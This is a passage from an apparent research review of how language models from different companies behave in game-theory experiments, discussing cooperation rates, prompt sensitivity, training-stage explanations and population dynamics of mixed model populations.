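GPT-4.1's cooperation rate also drops in the last round, from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, so the drop isn't limited to Google's models. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro fits Affonso's category of "strategic exploiters", which requires more than 50 percent cooperation in round nine. Among Anthropic's larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have nearly the same average cooperation rate, but their rates in round ten are 27 percentage points apart.

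Affonso suggests that the Claude models cooperate to the end because they value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they mention fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even in the final round. He also concedes that they may not apply backward induction. Their cooperation rates support the second explanation at least as well, because a tit-for-tat player that ignores the round number would also cooperate about as often in round ten as in round nine. Sonnet 4.5's partial drop doesn't fit either explanation neatly.

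A model that cooperates in the last round protects its partner but not itself. Affonso calls this kind of cooperation robust to exploitation at the end of the game, but he can only mean that the model will not exploit its partner. Gemini 3 Pro could still defect against it.

### How far the differences survive other wordings

Minor changes to a prompt's format often have little effect, but information about the opponent can change how a model plays. Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, their letters and the unit of payment. GPT-4 still rarely resumed cooperating with the program that defected once, except in two versions that paid in coins. When told that the program would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. But when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again.

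The amount of history in the prompt can also affect how a model plays. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 kept defecting when Fontana and colleagues showed it only the last ten rounds. When they showed it the whole game, it went back to cooperating, and cooperated in every round after about the fiftieth. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played the same way with the full history as with ten rounds.

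Changing the story around the game had larger effects. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four one-shot games, with each game in five settings. The players were delegates of two nations, two chief executives, two industry leaders choosing an environmental policy, two colleagues competing for promotion, or two friends. Each model gave 300 answers for every combination of game and setting.

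GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 differed in both how often they cooperated and what their cooperation depended on. GPT-4 mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but always cooperated when the other player was a friend. GPT-3.5 often defected even in a game where cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. Averaging the study's importance scores gives a rough measure of what drove each model's choices. The payoffs mattered about three times as much as the setting for GPT-4, the setting mattered about three times as much as the payoffs for GPT-3.5, and the two mattered almost equally for Llama 2.

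All three models cooperated most between friends, so the setting moved them in the same direction. However, the prompts also changed the goal, which may explain much of the effect. The chief executives had to seek the largest profit, while the friends had to choose what was best for their friendship and fitted their personal values. The options were also labelled C and D, the usual abbreviations for cooperate and defect, which could have helped the models recognise the game. Mutual cooperation did not give the highest joint payoff either, since two cooperators received 10 points together, while a defector and a cooperator received 12.

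*Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* (Roberts, Moore and Fisher, 2024) found another common shift when it tested four open models on a dilemma over a shared air conditioner and one over a shared life support system. Three of the four clearly preferred cooperation in the first story, while all four leaned towards self-interest in the second. People also cooperate less at high stakes. However, the study measured the probability that a model would call an option "best" or "worst", not its choice in a game, and the two stories differ in more than their stakes.

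Newer models are still sensitive to wording, as the bullet-list experiment by Ye and colleagues showed. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories, goals and personalities in his prompts but did not do so at scale, so the order of his models could depend on his wording. Twelve of his 25 averages lie between 35 and 57 percent. The bullet list moved GPT-5.2 by 27 points against fixed programs, and a change that large could easily reorder those averages. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is much more likely to hold under different wording, since it stays well above 27 points even after allowing for their different opponents.

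## Why models from different companies might play alike or differ

A language model's behavior comes from two stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, human feedback, written principles or reinforcement learning. Either stage could explain why models react alike in the beauty contest, or why Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates so much more than GPT-5 Nano.

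### Possible causes and their predictions

Companies train their models on much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of AI models' legal judgments, points to large shared web collections such as Common Crawl. The shared text includes standard games and their textbook solutions. If it makes models play alike, base models from different companies should already play similarly, and the similarity should be strongest in famous games and weaker in altered versions whose solutions aren't in the text.

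Post-training is similar across companies too, since all of them want a helpful and agreeable assistant. If this similarity explains why models play alike, base models should differ more than finished models do, and post-training should push every model in the same direction, presumably towards fair and cooperative play. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate of 1.5 percent is evidence against the simplest version of this idea.

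Some models also learn from text that other models wrote, either because a developer generated it for training or because it was on the web. This should make particular pairs of models match unusually closely, even in quirks that are rare in human writing.

The experiments could make models play alike, because researchers usually send every model the same prompt in the same format. If this is the only reason for the similarity, the models should play less alike when the format changes.

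Post-training can make models from different companies play differently, because companies can use different written principles, instructions for human raters and rewards. Models from one company should then play more like each other than like other companies' models, and their play could change abruptly between versions when the company changes its methods.

Two models may also agree because both can solve the game, so agreement in games with a correct answer is weak evidence of a common cause in their training. Comparing their mistakes, or their choices where there is no correct answer, is more informative.

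### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the 42 percent agreement on wrong answers in a dataset of 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. In a second dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points in the first dataset and 2 in the second, after adjusting for accuracy and, in the first dataset, for other shared features. Most of the agreement therefore does not depend on the models coming from the same company.

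More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes. In the second dataset, agreement rose by about 5.5 points when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher. Better models may have learned more of the same misconceptions, but errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because models that knew the right answer would all be marked wrong for choosing it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same option, which a faulty key could explain.

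Models also shared mistakes in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. People can also fall for an attractive wrong option, so their mistakes would be a better benchmark for this agreement than random choice.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

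In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the answers into vectors and measured how similar the vectors were, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

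The comparison with unrelated requests makes the models look more alike than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the models are still somewhat alike.

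Models from different companies also produce very similar ideas, at least on one topic. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

Unlike those two studies, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people. Wenger and Kenett gave 22 models and 102 people three creativity tests, with tasks such as listing unusual uses for a fork or naming ten unrelated words. In the statistical comparison, which included one model from each of seven developers, the models' answers were much more similar to each other than people's answers were. All the models had received the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant". Replacing it with one that encouraged creativity made their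 answers only slightly more varied, so the original wording is unlikely to be the main cause of the similarity.

Only weak evidence suggests that models become alike by learning from each other. In Jiang and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-V3's answers had a similarity of 0.81 to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and both models used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or synthetic text as possible causes but tested neither. The phrase could also come from ordinary advertising on the web.

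*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Overlapping web text could hardly produce such a close match, so a direct connection seems more likely.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

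Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for similarities among three base models by having them complete metaphors about five topics, including time, doubt and language. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's answer might, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 percent of its completions, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 percent of theirs. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. The completions were more varied when the prompt only introduced the metaphor.

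Base models from different developers can thus share favourite answers before any post-training, and an assistant-style prompt can bring them out. Shared text and a common prompt format may together produce this similarity. But base models don't always reflect human writing alone. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to repeat itself, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining text may have contained more assistant-style examples.

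In a second experiment, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama base model on 950 general example answers and 30 metaphors about other topics. The model then showed a clear favourite metaphor for four of the five topics. Adding one example of the favourite raised its share to between 48 and 92 percent. One example of a new metaphor, which compared time to a sandwich, had no such effect, and the model needed five to seven copies to pick it up. Claude had written all the added metaphors, so the experiment was also a small test of how one model learns from another. Companies train on far more examples, which could have larger effects.

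Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether differences between models also come from pretraining. They trained separate versions of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each model's own set of example answers and on the other's. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome appears as a gain or a loss. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models trained on the same example answers. Both base models are old and small, and the training left out the human feedback and written principles that companies also use.

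Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared base models with their post-trained versions in games, using 120 such pairs from 23 model families. The researchers showed the models situations that people had faced, rather than having the models play, and compared the probabilities the models gave to each option with what people had chosen in 10,050 decisions.

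In bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the base model predicted people's choices better than its post-trained version in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the post-trained version was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and its predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium. Post-training therefore seems to push models from many developers in the same direction, and it may account for some of their closeness to textbook solutions. However, a model that predicts others will play the equilibrium won't necessarily play it itself.

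The prompt format explains at most part of this result. The base models' lead in the multi-round games was about ten to one when each model received its usual format. It fell to about five to one when both received the same format, whether plain text or the assistant format.

Teo had base and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 play a public goods game. The post-trained versions contributed more in the first round, and post-training affected first-round contributions more than model size, temperature, compression or framing did. The post-trained 32-billion-parameter model also contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens, out of 20, when the game had no fixed end. No base model of any size responded to this change. The base models may have been less inclined to cooperate or just worse at following the instructions.

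### Games that recall does not solve

Altering a game can separate recall from calculation, as Bin Tareaf did by adding a payment for rejection to the ultimatum game. But that experiment doesn't show that familiar text made the models alike, because their thresholds for accepting an offer already differed in the standard game.

In Zhang and Sarkar's altered games, three models from different companies usually agreed because they found the correct action, which they could not have memorised for those particular numbers. They may instead have learned how to solve such games from similar text.

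Teo marked the final round of his game, yet the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing at four of the five temperatures. He concludes that it had learned to associate long games with cooperation and did not work backwards from the end. A preference for cooperating in every round would produce the same behavior, so the test shows more clearly that the model failed to defect than that it relied on recall.

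### Affonso's explanation

Affonso attributes the models' similar competence to the mathematical and logical content of their shared pretraining text, and their different levels of cooperation to each company's post-training. The large changes in cooperation between model versions fit this account, as does the effect of post-training on Teo's Qwen models.

Affonso also tested whether the models' written reasoning clustered by company. He used silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when a model's reasoning resembles that of its own company's models more than that of any other company's. Anthropic's models scored between 0.20 and 0.62, but OpenAI's scored between −0.68 and −0.54, and the overall score was 0.001. The clustering was therefore largely limited to Anthropic's models. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's constitutional AI, which trains models with written principles,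 makes their reasoning more consistent than other companies' use of human feedback does. However, the scores are based on word use, so they may partly reflect a shared writing style.

The other half of Affonso's explanation is weaker. Models can agree in competitive games because the games have correct answers, and Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that post-training also moves models towards equilibrium. Affonso doesn't fully separate the effects of pretraining and post-training either. He attributes the models' similar caution about risk to training that penalises extreme outputs, and suggests that larger models cooperate more because they can better represent norms absorbed in pretraining. If either stage can explain both similarities and differences between models, the pattern of results cannot show which stage caused them.

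### Why existing models cannot settle the question

Affonso acknowledges that observational data cannot identify the cause. The difficulty is that every company combines its own base model with its own post-training. Suppose company A's model cooperates 70 percent of the time and company B's 20 percent. The following hypothetical cooperation rates, in percent, show three explanations that fit:

| Base model and post-training | Only post-training matters | Only the base model matters | Both must come from A |
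|---|---|---|---|
| Base A, post-training A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Base A, post-training B | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Base B, post-training A | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Base B, post-training B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Only the first and last combinations are on the market, and their rates are the same under all three explanations. Testing models from more companies doesn't help, because each company adds both another base model and another post-training method. Comparing versions from one company would help only if the company changed just one stage between them. Otherwise, a jump in cooperation from one Gemini model to the next could come from either stage.

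An experiment would have to create the two missing combinations, as Itzhak and colleagues did for cognitive biases. Each of the four models would play the prisoner's dilemma, the beauty contest and altered versions of both, in several prompt formats and after training with several random seeds. If Affonso is right, cooperation should depend on which post-training a model received, while all four models should play the beauty contest similarly. The base models should also play it similarly before post-training, as far as they can follow the rules.

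The same design could test whether models pick up their style of play from other models. Researchers could train copies of one base model on general answers from two different chatbots, leaving out anything about games, and check whether each copy starts to play like the chatbot it was trained on.

University researchers would have to use openly available models and training methods. Their results could show that post-training can produce large differences in cooperation, but not that it produced the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano. Anthropic and OpenAI could examine that directly by running the games on versions of their models saved at each stage of training.

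The effect of shared training text is the hardest to isolate, because researchers would have to pretrain one model on text that includes game theory and another on text that doesn't. Itzhak and colleagues consider pretraining the same model on different bodies of text too costly to be realistic. A small model would be cheaper, but it might be too weak to solve the games either way.

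## Predicting play when dispositions are fixed and shared

An analyst can predict how a population of AI agents will play by knowing what each model does, how common the model is and whether its behavior stays the same. The analyst doesn't need to know which stage of training produced each model's disposition. Standard game theory instead starts with players who adjust to one another.

### What a Nash prediction assumes

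A Nash equilibrium is a reasonable prediction of play if four conditions hold:

- Best replies: each player chooses what pays it most, given what it expects the others to do.
- Correct beliefs: these expectations are right, including the probabilities with which others mix their actions.
- Independence: players who randomise do so separately, so one player's draw carries no information about another's.
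- Separate decision makers: nobody chooses for two players at once.

A fixed disposition breaks the conditions about best replies and beliefs, because the model makes its usual choice whether or not that is the best reply to its actual opponent. The players' choices can still be independent. For example, if a model shows heads 60 percent of the time in matching pennies, whoever it plays, two copies that draw separately show different sides 48 percent of the time. The copy that wins when the sides differ could win 60 percent of the time by always showing tails, so the pair is not in equilibrium even though the draws are independent. The condition about separate decision makers can fail when one provider controls both players, but that problem is distinct from the players being alike.

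If players cannot be assumed to hold correct beliefs and best-reply to them, the analyst can start from the share of each type of player and calculate what each action earns against that mix. A player who does optimise should choose the action that earns the most. That player could be a person, a trading firm or a model that reasons well about its opponents.

### Offers to a mixed group of responders

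Take an ultimatum game over 100 units. A share r of the responders rejects every offer below 40, and the rest accept anything from 1 upwards. A proposer who wants as many units as possible should offer either 40 or 1, since any other offer gives away units without winning more acceptances. Offering 40 leaves 60 units for certain. Offering 1 leaves 99 units if the responder accepts, or 99(1 − r) on average. So offering 40 pays when

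60 > 99(1 − r), or r > 39/99.

Backward induction predicts an offer of 1. This is a selfish proposer's best offer as long as fewer than 39 percent of responders are strict. Above that share, the proposer offers 40 to everyone, including responders who would have taken 1.

With more than two thresholds, the proposer can find the best offer by multiplying what it would keep by the share of responders that would accept. If responders are split equally among the six models whose average thresholds Araujo and Uhlig measured, the best offer is 16.5 percent. Four of the six models accept it, so the proposer earns 55.7 percent of the sum on average. An offer of 46.7 percent, which all six accept, earns 53.3 percent. If the two strictest models' joint share rose from a third to above 36 percent, the best offer would jump to 46.7 percent. A small change in which models people use can cause a large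 change in offers.

A proposer also learns more from one rejection when responders are alike. Suppose a proposer will meet many responders, each equally likely to be strict or lenient. If they are unrelated people, the proposer learns nothing about the next one from a rejection, so it should always offer 40 and earn 60. If they are all copies of one model, a single offer of 1 reveals whether they are all strict or all lenient. The proposer then earns either 60 or 99 from every later responder, which is 79.5 on average. In practice, the proposer might need a few test offers because a model's answers vary between runs.

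### Guesses in a mixed beauty contest

Suppose people guess 37 on average in the two-thirds beauty contest and models guess 18, roughly what Alekseenko and colleagues' models did. If models make up a share m of a large group, the average guess is 37 − 19m, and the target is

2/3 × (37 − 19m).

The best guess is the target, which is 24.7 if everyone is human, 18.3 if half of the players are models and 12 if all of them are. The models guess 18, which is right when they make up about 53 percent of the group, too low when their share is smaller and too high when it is larger.

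The formula leaves out the optimisers' effect on the average, which is negligible only if there are few of them. If a share z of the group optimises and each optimiser allows for the others, they all guess

2(1 − z)(37 − 19m) / (3 − 2z),

where m is now the share of models among the remaining players. With m at one half, the best guess is 18.3 for a lone optimiser, 13.8 if half of the group optimises and 4.6 if 90 percent do. It reaches zero, the Nash equilibrium, only when nobody plays a fixed guess any more.

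An optimiser also needs a correct estimate of m. A player who thinks that everyone else is a model guesses 12, but if models make up only a fifth of the group, the target is 22.1. Ebrahimi and colleagues analyse a related error, in which players mostly see opponents who reason almost as deeply as they do. If levels of reasoning follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5 and the visibility parameter p is 0.5, every player who reasons at all acts as if the average level were 1.5/0.5, or 3. The deepest reasoners can then guess too low and lose to players who reason less deeply, even though they make no mistake in their reasoning.

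### What people expect from model opponents

People may also change their guesses when they know they face models. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested this with 72 university students, who played three-player contests for a prize of £3. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models, and the share of students who guessed zero rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent.

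Eleven students guessed zero against the models. Six explained that the models would be able to reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number so that everyone would share the prize. Both expectations were wrong, as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had both guessed 50 when Barak and Costa-Gomes gave them the same contest.

The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because every guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. More generally, if two opponents both guess a and the third player guesses a lower number x, the target is (2x + 4a)/9, which is always closer to x than to a. A player who is confident that two models will give the same answer can therefore choose zero without knowing what that answer will be. This only works in small groups, since a guess of zero loses against four identical opponents.

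Practice may explain part of the drop in guesses, since every student played against people before playing against the models. In three of the four sessions, students played the comparable contest against people late in the first series, after they had already had some practice. In those sessions, the average guess was only 4.1 points lower against the models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students still chose zero more often against the models (16.7 percent compared with 5.6 percent), but with 54 students the evidence for this difference is also weak. Students with strong strategic skills chose zero against the models more often than the others did. The size of that group is unclear, because the paper classifies 12 students as highly skilled but reports a test with 17.

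If people do guess lower against models, the human average of 37 isn't fixed. If it fell by six points in a group that is half models, the target would be 16.3 instead of 18.3. Forecasting play in a mixed population therefore requires data from mixed groups, which human-only experiments cannot supply.

### Three types in a ten-round dilemma

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, three simple types cover much of the behaviour that Affonso observed. A conditional cooperator plays tit-for-tat to the end, roughly as Claude Opus 4.6 does. A late defector does the same for nine rounds and always defects in round ten, much like Gemini 3 Pro. A constant defector, such as GPT-5 Nano, never or almost never cooperates. Over ten rounds, the types earn these totals:

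| Player | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a late defector | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| Late defector | 32 | 28 | 9 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 14 | 10 |

The first case is a population of only conditional cooperators, at a share c, and constant defectors. The cooperators earn 30c + 9(1 − c), or 9 + 21c, and the defectors earn 14c + 10(1 − c), or 10 + 4c. The cooperators earn more when 17c exceeds 1, so they need only 1/17 of the population, or about 6 percent. This share is small because a cooperator earns only one point less than a defector would when it meets a defector, but 16 points more when it meets another cooperator.

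With n rounds, this threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which is 1/7 for five rounds and about 1 in 2,000 for a thousand. Long games therefore favour conditional cooperation even when almost everyone else defects. Singh's results are consistent with this. The language models in that study mostly reciprocated, and both their wins and their lead in points over classic strategies grew with the number of rounds.

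Conditional cooperators earn less than late defectors in any mix of the two types. If late defectors make up a share s of the population, they earn 32 − 4s and conditional cooperators earn 30 − 3s, a difference of 2 − s, which is always positive. Adding constant defectors doesn't help the conditional cooperators, because both cooperative types earn 9 against them.

The frontier models in Affonso's experiment never played each other, so these payoffs are a testable forecast. If Gemini 3 Pro played a model that cooperated to the end, it should earn 32 points and the other model 27. The forecast fails if either model plays differently against another model than it did against the fixed programs in the experiment.

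### When successful types spread

Shares of types can change over time, for example because users switch to models that earn them more. Replicator dynamics describe this process with one rule. If xᵢ is the share of type i, then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (average payoff of type i − average payoff in the population).

A type's share grows when the type earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies this rule to strategies that language models wrote. It calculates what each strategy earns against every other, starts with equal shares of three types and tracks how they change.

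The ten-round dilemma is an example, with a simplified version in which each type's next share is its current share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. If the population starts with 30 percent conditional cooperators, 30 percent late defectors and 40 percent constant defectors, they earn an average of 20.7, 21.6 and 12.4 points, respectively. After one step, their shares are about 35, 37 and 28 percent. Both cooperative types grow at the expense of the constant defectors, so the population looks increasingly cooperative for a while. Once few constant defectors are left, the late defectors keep gaining on the conditional cooperators and eventually replace them.

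The process could continue. In a population of late defectors, who earn 28 points from each other, a type that defects from round nine onwards earns 30 against them. After it takes over, a type that defects from round eight does better than it, and so on back to round one. This is backward induction, except that nobody has to reason it through. But selection works only on types that exist, so if no company offers a model that defects from round nine, the population stays with late defectors and nine rounds of cooperation.

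Users who pick a model for its payoff are playing a game in which the models are their strategies. With the three types in the table, this game has two stable outcomes: all users choose late defectors, or all choose constant defectors. In either case, no user can do better by switching models if the others don't switch. A Nash prediction can therefore make sense for users' choice of model even when it fails for the models' play.

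### When like meets like

The calculations so far assume that every player is equally likely to meet any other. Bergstrom (2003), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, dropped this assumption. He studied players who always cooperate or always defect, and used an index of assortativity to measure how strongly players tend to meet their own type. The index, here called a, is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector meets a cooperator. It is 0 if players meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type.

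Suppose each trading platform gives all its customers the same model. If 40 percent of deals are within a platform and the rest are between random partners, a is 0.4. Assortment can also arise when players choose their partners. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* covers the case where players' clues about each other's type are only partly reliable.

In a one-shot dilemma with the usual payoffs and a share x of cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability a + (1 − a)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − a)x. Cooperators earn more when

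3a − 1 > (1 − a)x.

Cooperators always earn less and disappear if a is below 1/3, and they always earn more if it is above 1/2. Between those values the two types coexist, and when a is 0.4, cooperators settle at a third of the population. So assuming random matching gives bad predictions of cooperation if agents mostly deal with copies of themselves.

The same thresholds apply to the survival of conditional cooperators alongside late defectors in the ten-round game. Both types cooperate with their own type and with each other for the first nine rounds, so the last round is a one-shot dilemma between them. Conditional cooperators need much less assortment against constant defectors, where even a tiny group of them grows if a is above 1/21.

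Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences, rather than which actions, survive in the long run. The type they call homo moralis maximises

(1 − w) × (own payoff, given the other's choice) + w × (own payoff if the other made the same choice).

A player with w = 0 is selfish, while one with w = 1 chooses the action that would give it the highest payoff if everyone chose it. Alger and Weibull show that when players cannot see each other's preferences, the stable value of w equals the index of assortativity. In the one-shot dilemma, a player that must choose a single action cooperates with a cooperator when w exceeds 1/2, and even with a defector when w exceeds 1/3. These thresholds are the same as the two given earlier, but they change if the player can mix its actions.

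Outcomes also depend on whether players can recognise each other's type. Alger and Weibull summarise earlier work on random matching, in which selfish preferences win when preferences are hidden but usually lose to other preferences when preferences are visible. In the ultimatum game, proposers who can see which model they face offer 40 to a strict responder and 1 to a lenient one, so the strict responder earns more. If proposers cannot see this, both responders receive the same offer, and the lenient one earns at least as much because it also accepts low offers that the strict one rejects. A marketplace that displays the name of each agent's model could therefore reward different dispositions from one that hides it.

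### Tournaments and simulated populations

Some experiments have let populations of models and programs evolve, including the King's College London and Oxford tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025). Most of these tournaments started with two players of each of twelve types: ten classic programs, a model from OpenAI and a model from Google. In each of five phases, every player played every other in a repeated dilemma. After each phase, the number of players of each type changed with the square of that type's average score relative to the field, which made selection stronger than under the plain replicator rule.

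Each game had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament. If this chance is p, two conditional cooperators earn 3/p each on average when they play each other, and a constant defector earns 4 + 1/p against a conditional cooperator. Mutual cooperation earns more when p is below 1/2. In theory, cooperation can therefore last in the 10 and 25 percent tournaments but not in the 75 percent one.

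The results fit this prediction. At 75 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. The other 8 survivors were copies of a program that opens with a defection and then plays tit-for-tat. GPT-4o mini, which cooperated 96 percent of the time compared with Gemini's 2 percent, died out after two phases. The two models' average scores over all phases were nearly equal, at 2.17 and 2.21 points per move, but Gemini's average includes later phases, after GPT-4o mini had died out, when Gemini mostly met other defectors and earned little.

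Gemini cooperated 85 percent of the time when each round had a 10 percent chance of ending the game, and 77 percent of the time when that chance was 25 percent. An analyst who treated its cooperation rate as fixed would have predicted the wrong winner when the chance was 75 percent. A forecast has to use the model's response rule, including how the model reacts to the expected length of the game. The prompt told the models to maximise their score, so these rates don't show how they play without a goal.

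In the 25 percent tournament with the same two models, the number of players of each type didn't change over five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the strategies were balanced, but rounding may explain it just as well. With two players of each type, a type normally had to score about 12 percent above the average to gain a player, or 13 percent below it to lose one, so smaller differences in score had no effect on the number of players.

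The last tournament is the closest to a mixed population of models from rival companies. It began with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, a program that estimates its opponent's strategy and one that plays at random. The random program died out, leaving 6 copies of Gemini, 3 of GPT-4o mini, 5 of Claude and 6 of the estimating program. All three models cooperated more than 92 percent of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more here because it recognised capable opponents. Gemini could also have cooperated more without changing its response rule, since a conditional cooperator cooperates more when others do. Each tournament ran only once, so the final order of the three models could be due to luck.

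*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested newer models with a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar used the scores to simulate populations of 12 players, in which higher scorers were more likely to reproduce. Each simulation ran until one attitude had taken over. In some simulations, each action had a 10 percent chance of flipping by mistake. The table shows the percentage of simulations in which the aggressive attitude took over with the standard prompt.

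| Model | Equal start | Equal start, with mistakes | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Expected by chance | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

The length of the matches offers a simpler explanation for much of the pattern of low numbers, which Zúñiga Bolívar describes as a cooperative bias that the models share. In 1,000 rounds, conditional cooperators need only a tiny share of the population to beat constant defectors, whoever wrote the programs. Mistakes weaken this advantage because one accidental defection can set off long retaliation between two tit-for-tat players. By a rough calculation, tit-for-tat needs about 12 percent of the population with a 10 percent error rate, compared with 0.05 percent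 without mistakes. This fits the higher numbers in the columns with mistakes.

The wording of the task mattered as much as the choice of model. When the prompt described a real-life situation, such as a trade negotiation, instead of a game, the aggressive attitude won more often for all four models. In runs that started with an aggressive majority and had no mistakes, its share of wins rose from 24 to 65 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 12 to 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zúñiga Bolívar says the results correlate most strongly with the model's provider, but that the two Google models sometimes differ more from each other than from other companies' models.

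Provider rankings also change between studies. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, but he points out that OpenAI's model came last in cooperation in an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which used older models and a different game. He also cites later work by Willis and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of agents that copy each other's strategies and found that newer models made outcomes worse.

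None of Zúñiga Bolívar's simulated populations mixes strategies from different models, so he leaves open what happens when a Gemini agent meets a GPT agent. The aggressive and cooperative attitudes also came from instructions, so the results describe how well each model writes a given kind of strategy, not which kind it would choose by itself.

### Users may choose models for other reasons

In replicator dynamics, types spread because they earn more in the game. People usually choose a language model for its price or its skill at other tasks, or because it came with their software. Affonso notes that companies currently use capability benchmarks, which don't measure cooperation, to decide which models to deploy. A model that does badly in bargaining could become more common because it writes good code.

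Users would also find it hard to select for payoffs even if they wanted to. In a population of conditional cooperators, a late defector earns 32 points instead of 30. A user sees only what their own agent earned, and cannot easily tell whether another model would have earned 7 percent more from the same partners. Firms could more plausibly select by payoff where they run many similar deals and compare agents by their profits, as in automated trading or procurement.

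This objection concerns how the shares of types change. The best offer or guess against a given mix does not depend on why each user chose a model.

Shares can also change much faster than replicator dynamics allow, because an update changes every copy of a model at once. Suppose 15 percent of responders in an ultimatum market reject offers below 40, and a model that represents another 30 percent accepts anything. If a new version of that model also rejects offers below 40, the strict share rises from 15 to 45 percent. That is above 39/99, so the best offer to an unidentified responder rises from 1 to 40, even though no user has switched to another model.

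## When one provider advises both sides

When a provider updates its model, it changes the choices of many users at once, and some of those users deal with each other. A provider that cares about the outcomes of all its users can have a reason to make them cooperate even when no individual user has a reason to.

Suppose two models from different companies both always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. They play alike, but each company can change only its own model. If one company made its model cooperate, that model's user would drop from 1 point to 0. Now suppose one company sets both choices. The two users together earn 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. A company that wants the highest total for its users will have both cooperate, which is an ordinary best reply. A signal that both players receive, as in a correlated equilibrium,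 would not lead separate decision makers to cooperate here, because a player who receives the signal to cooperate still earns more by defecting.

### Providers as players

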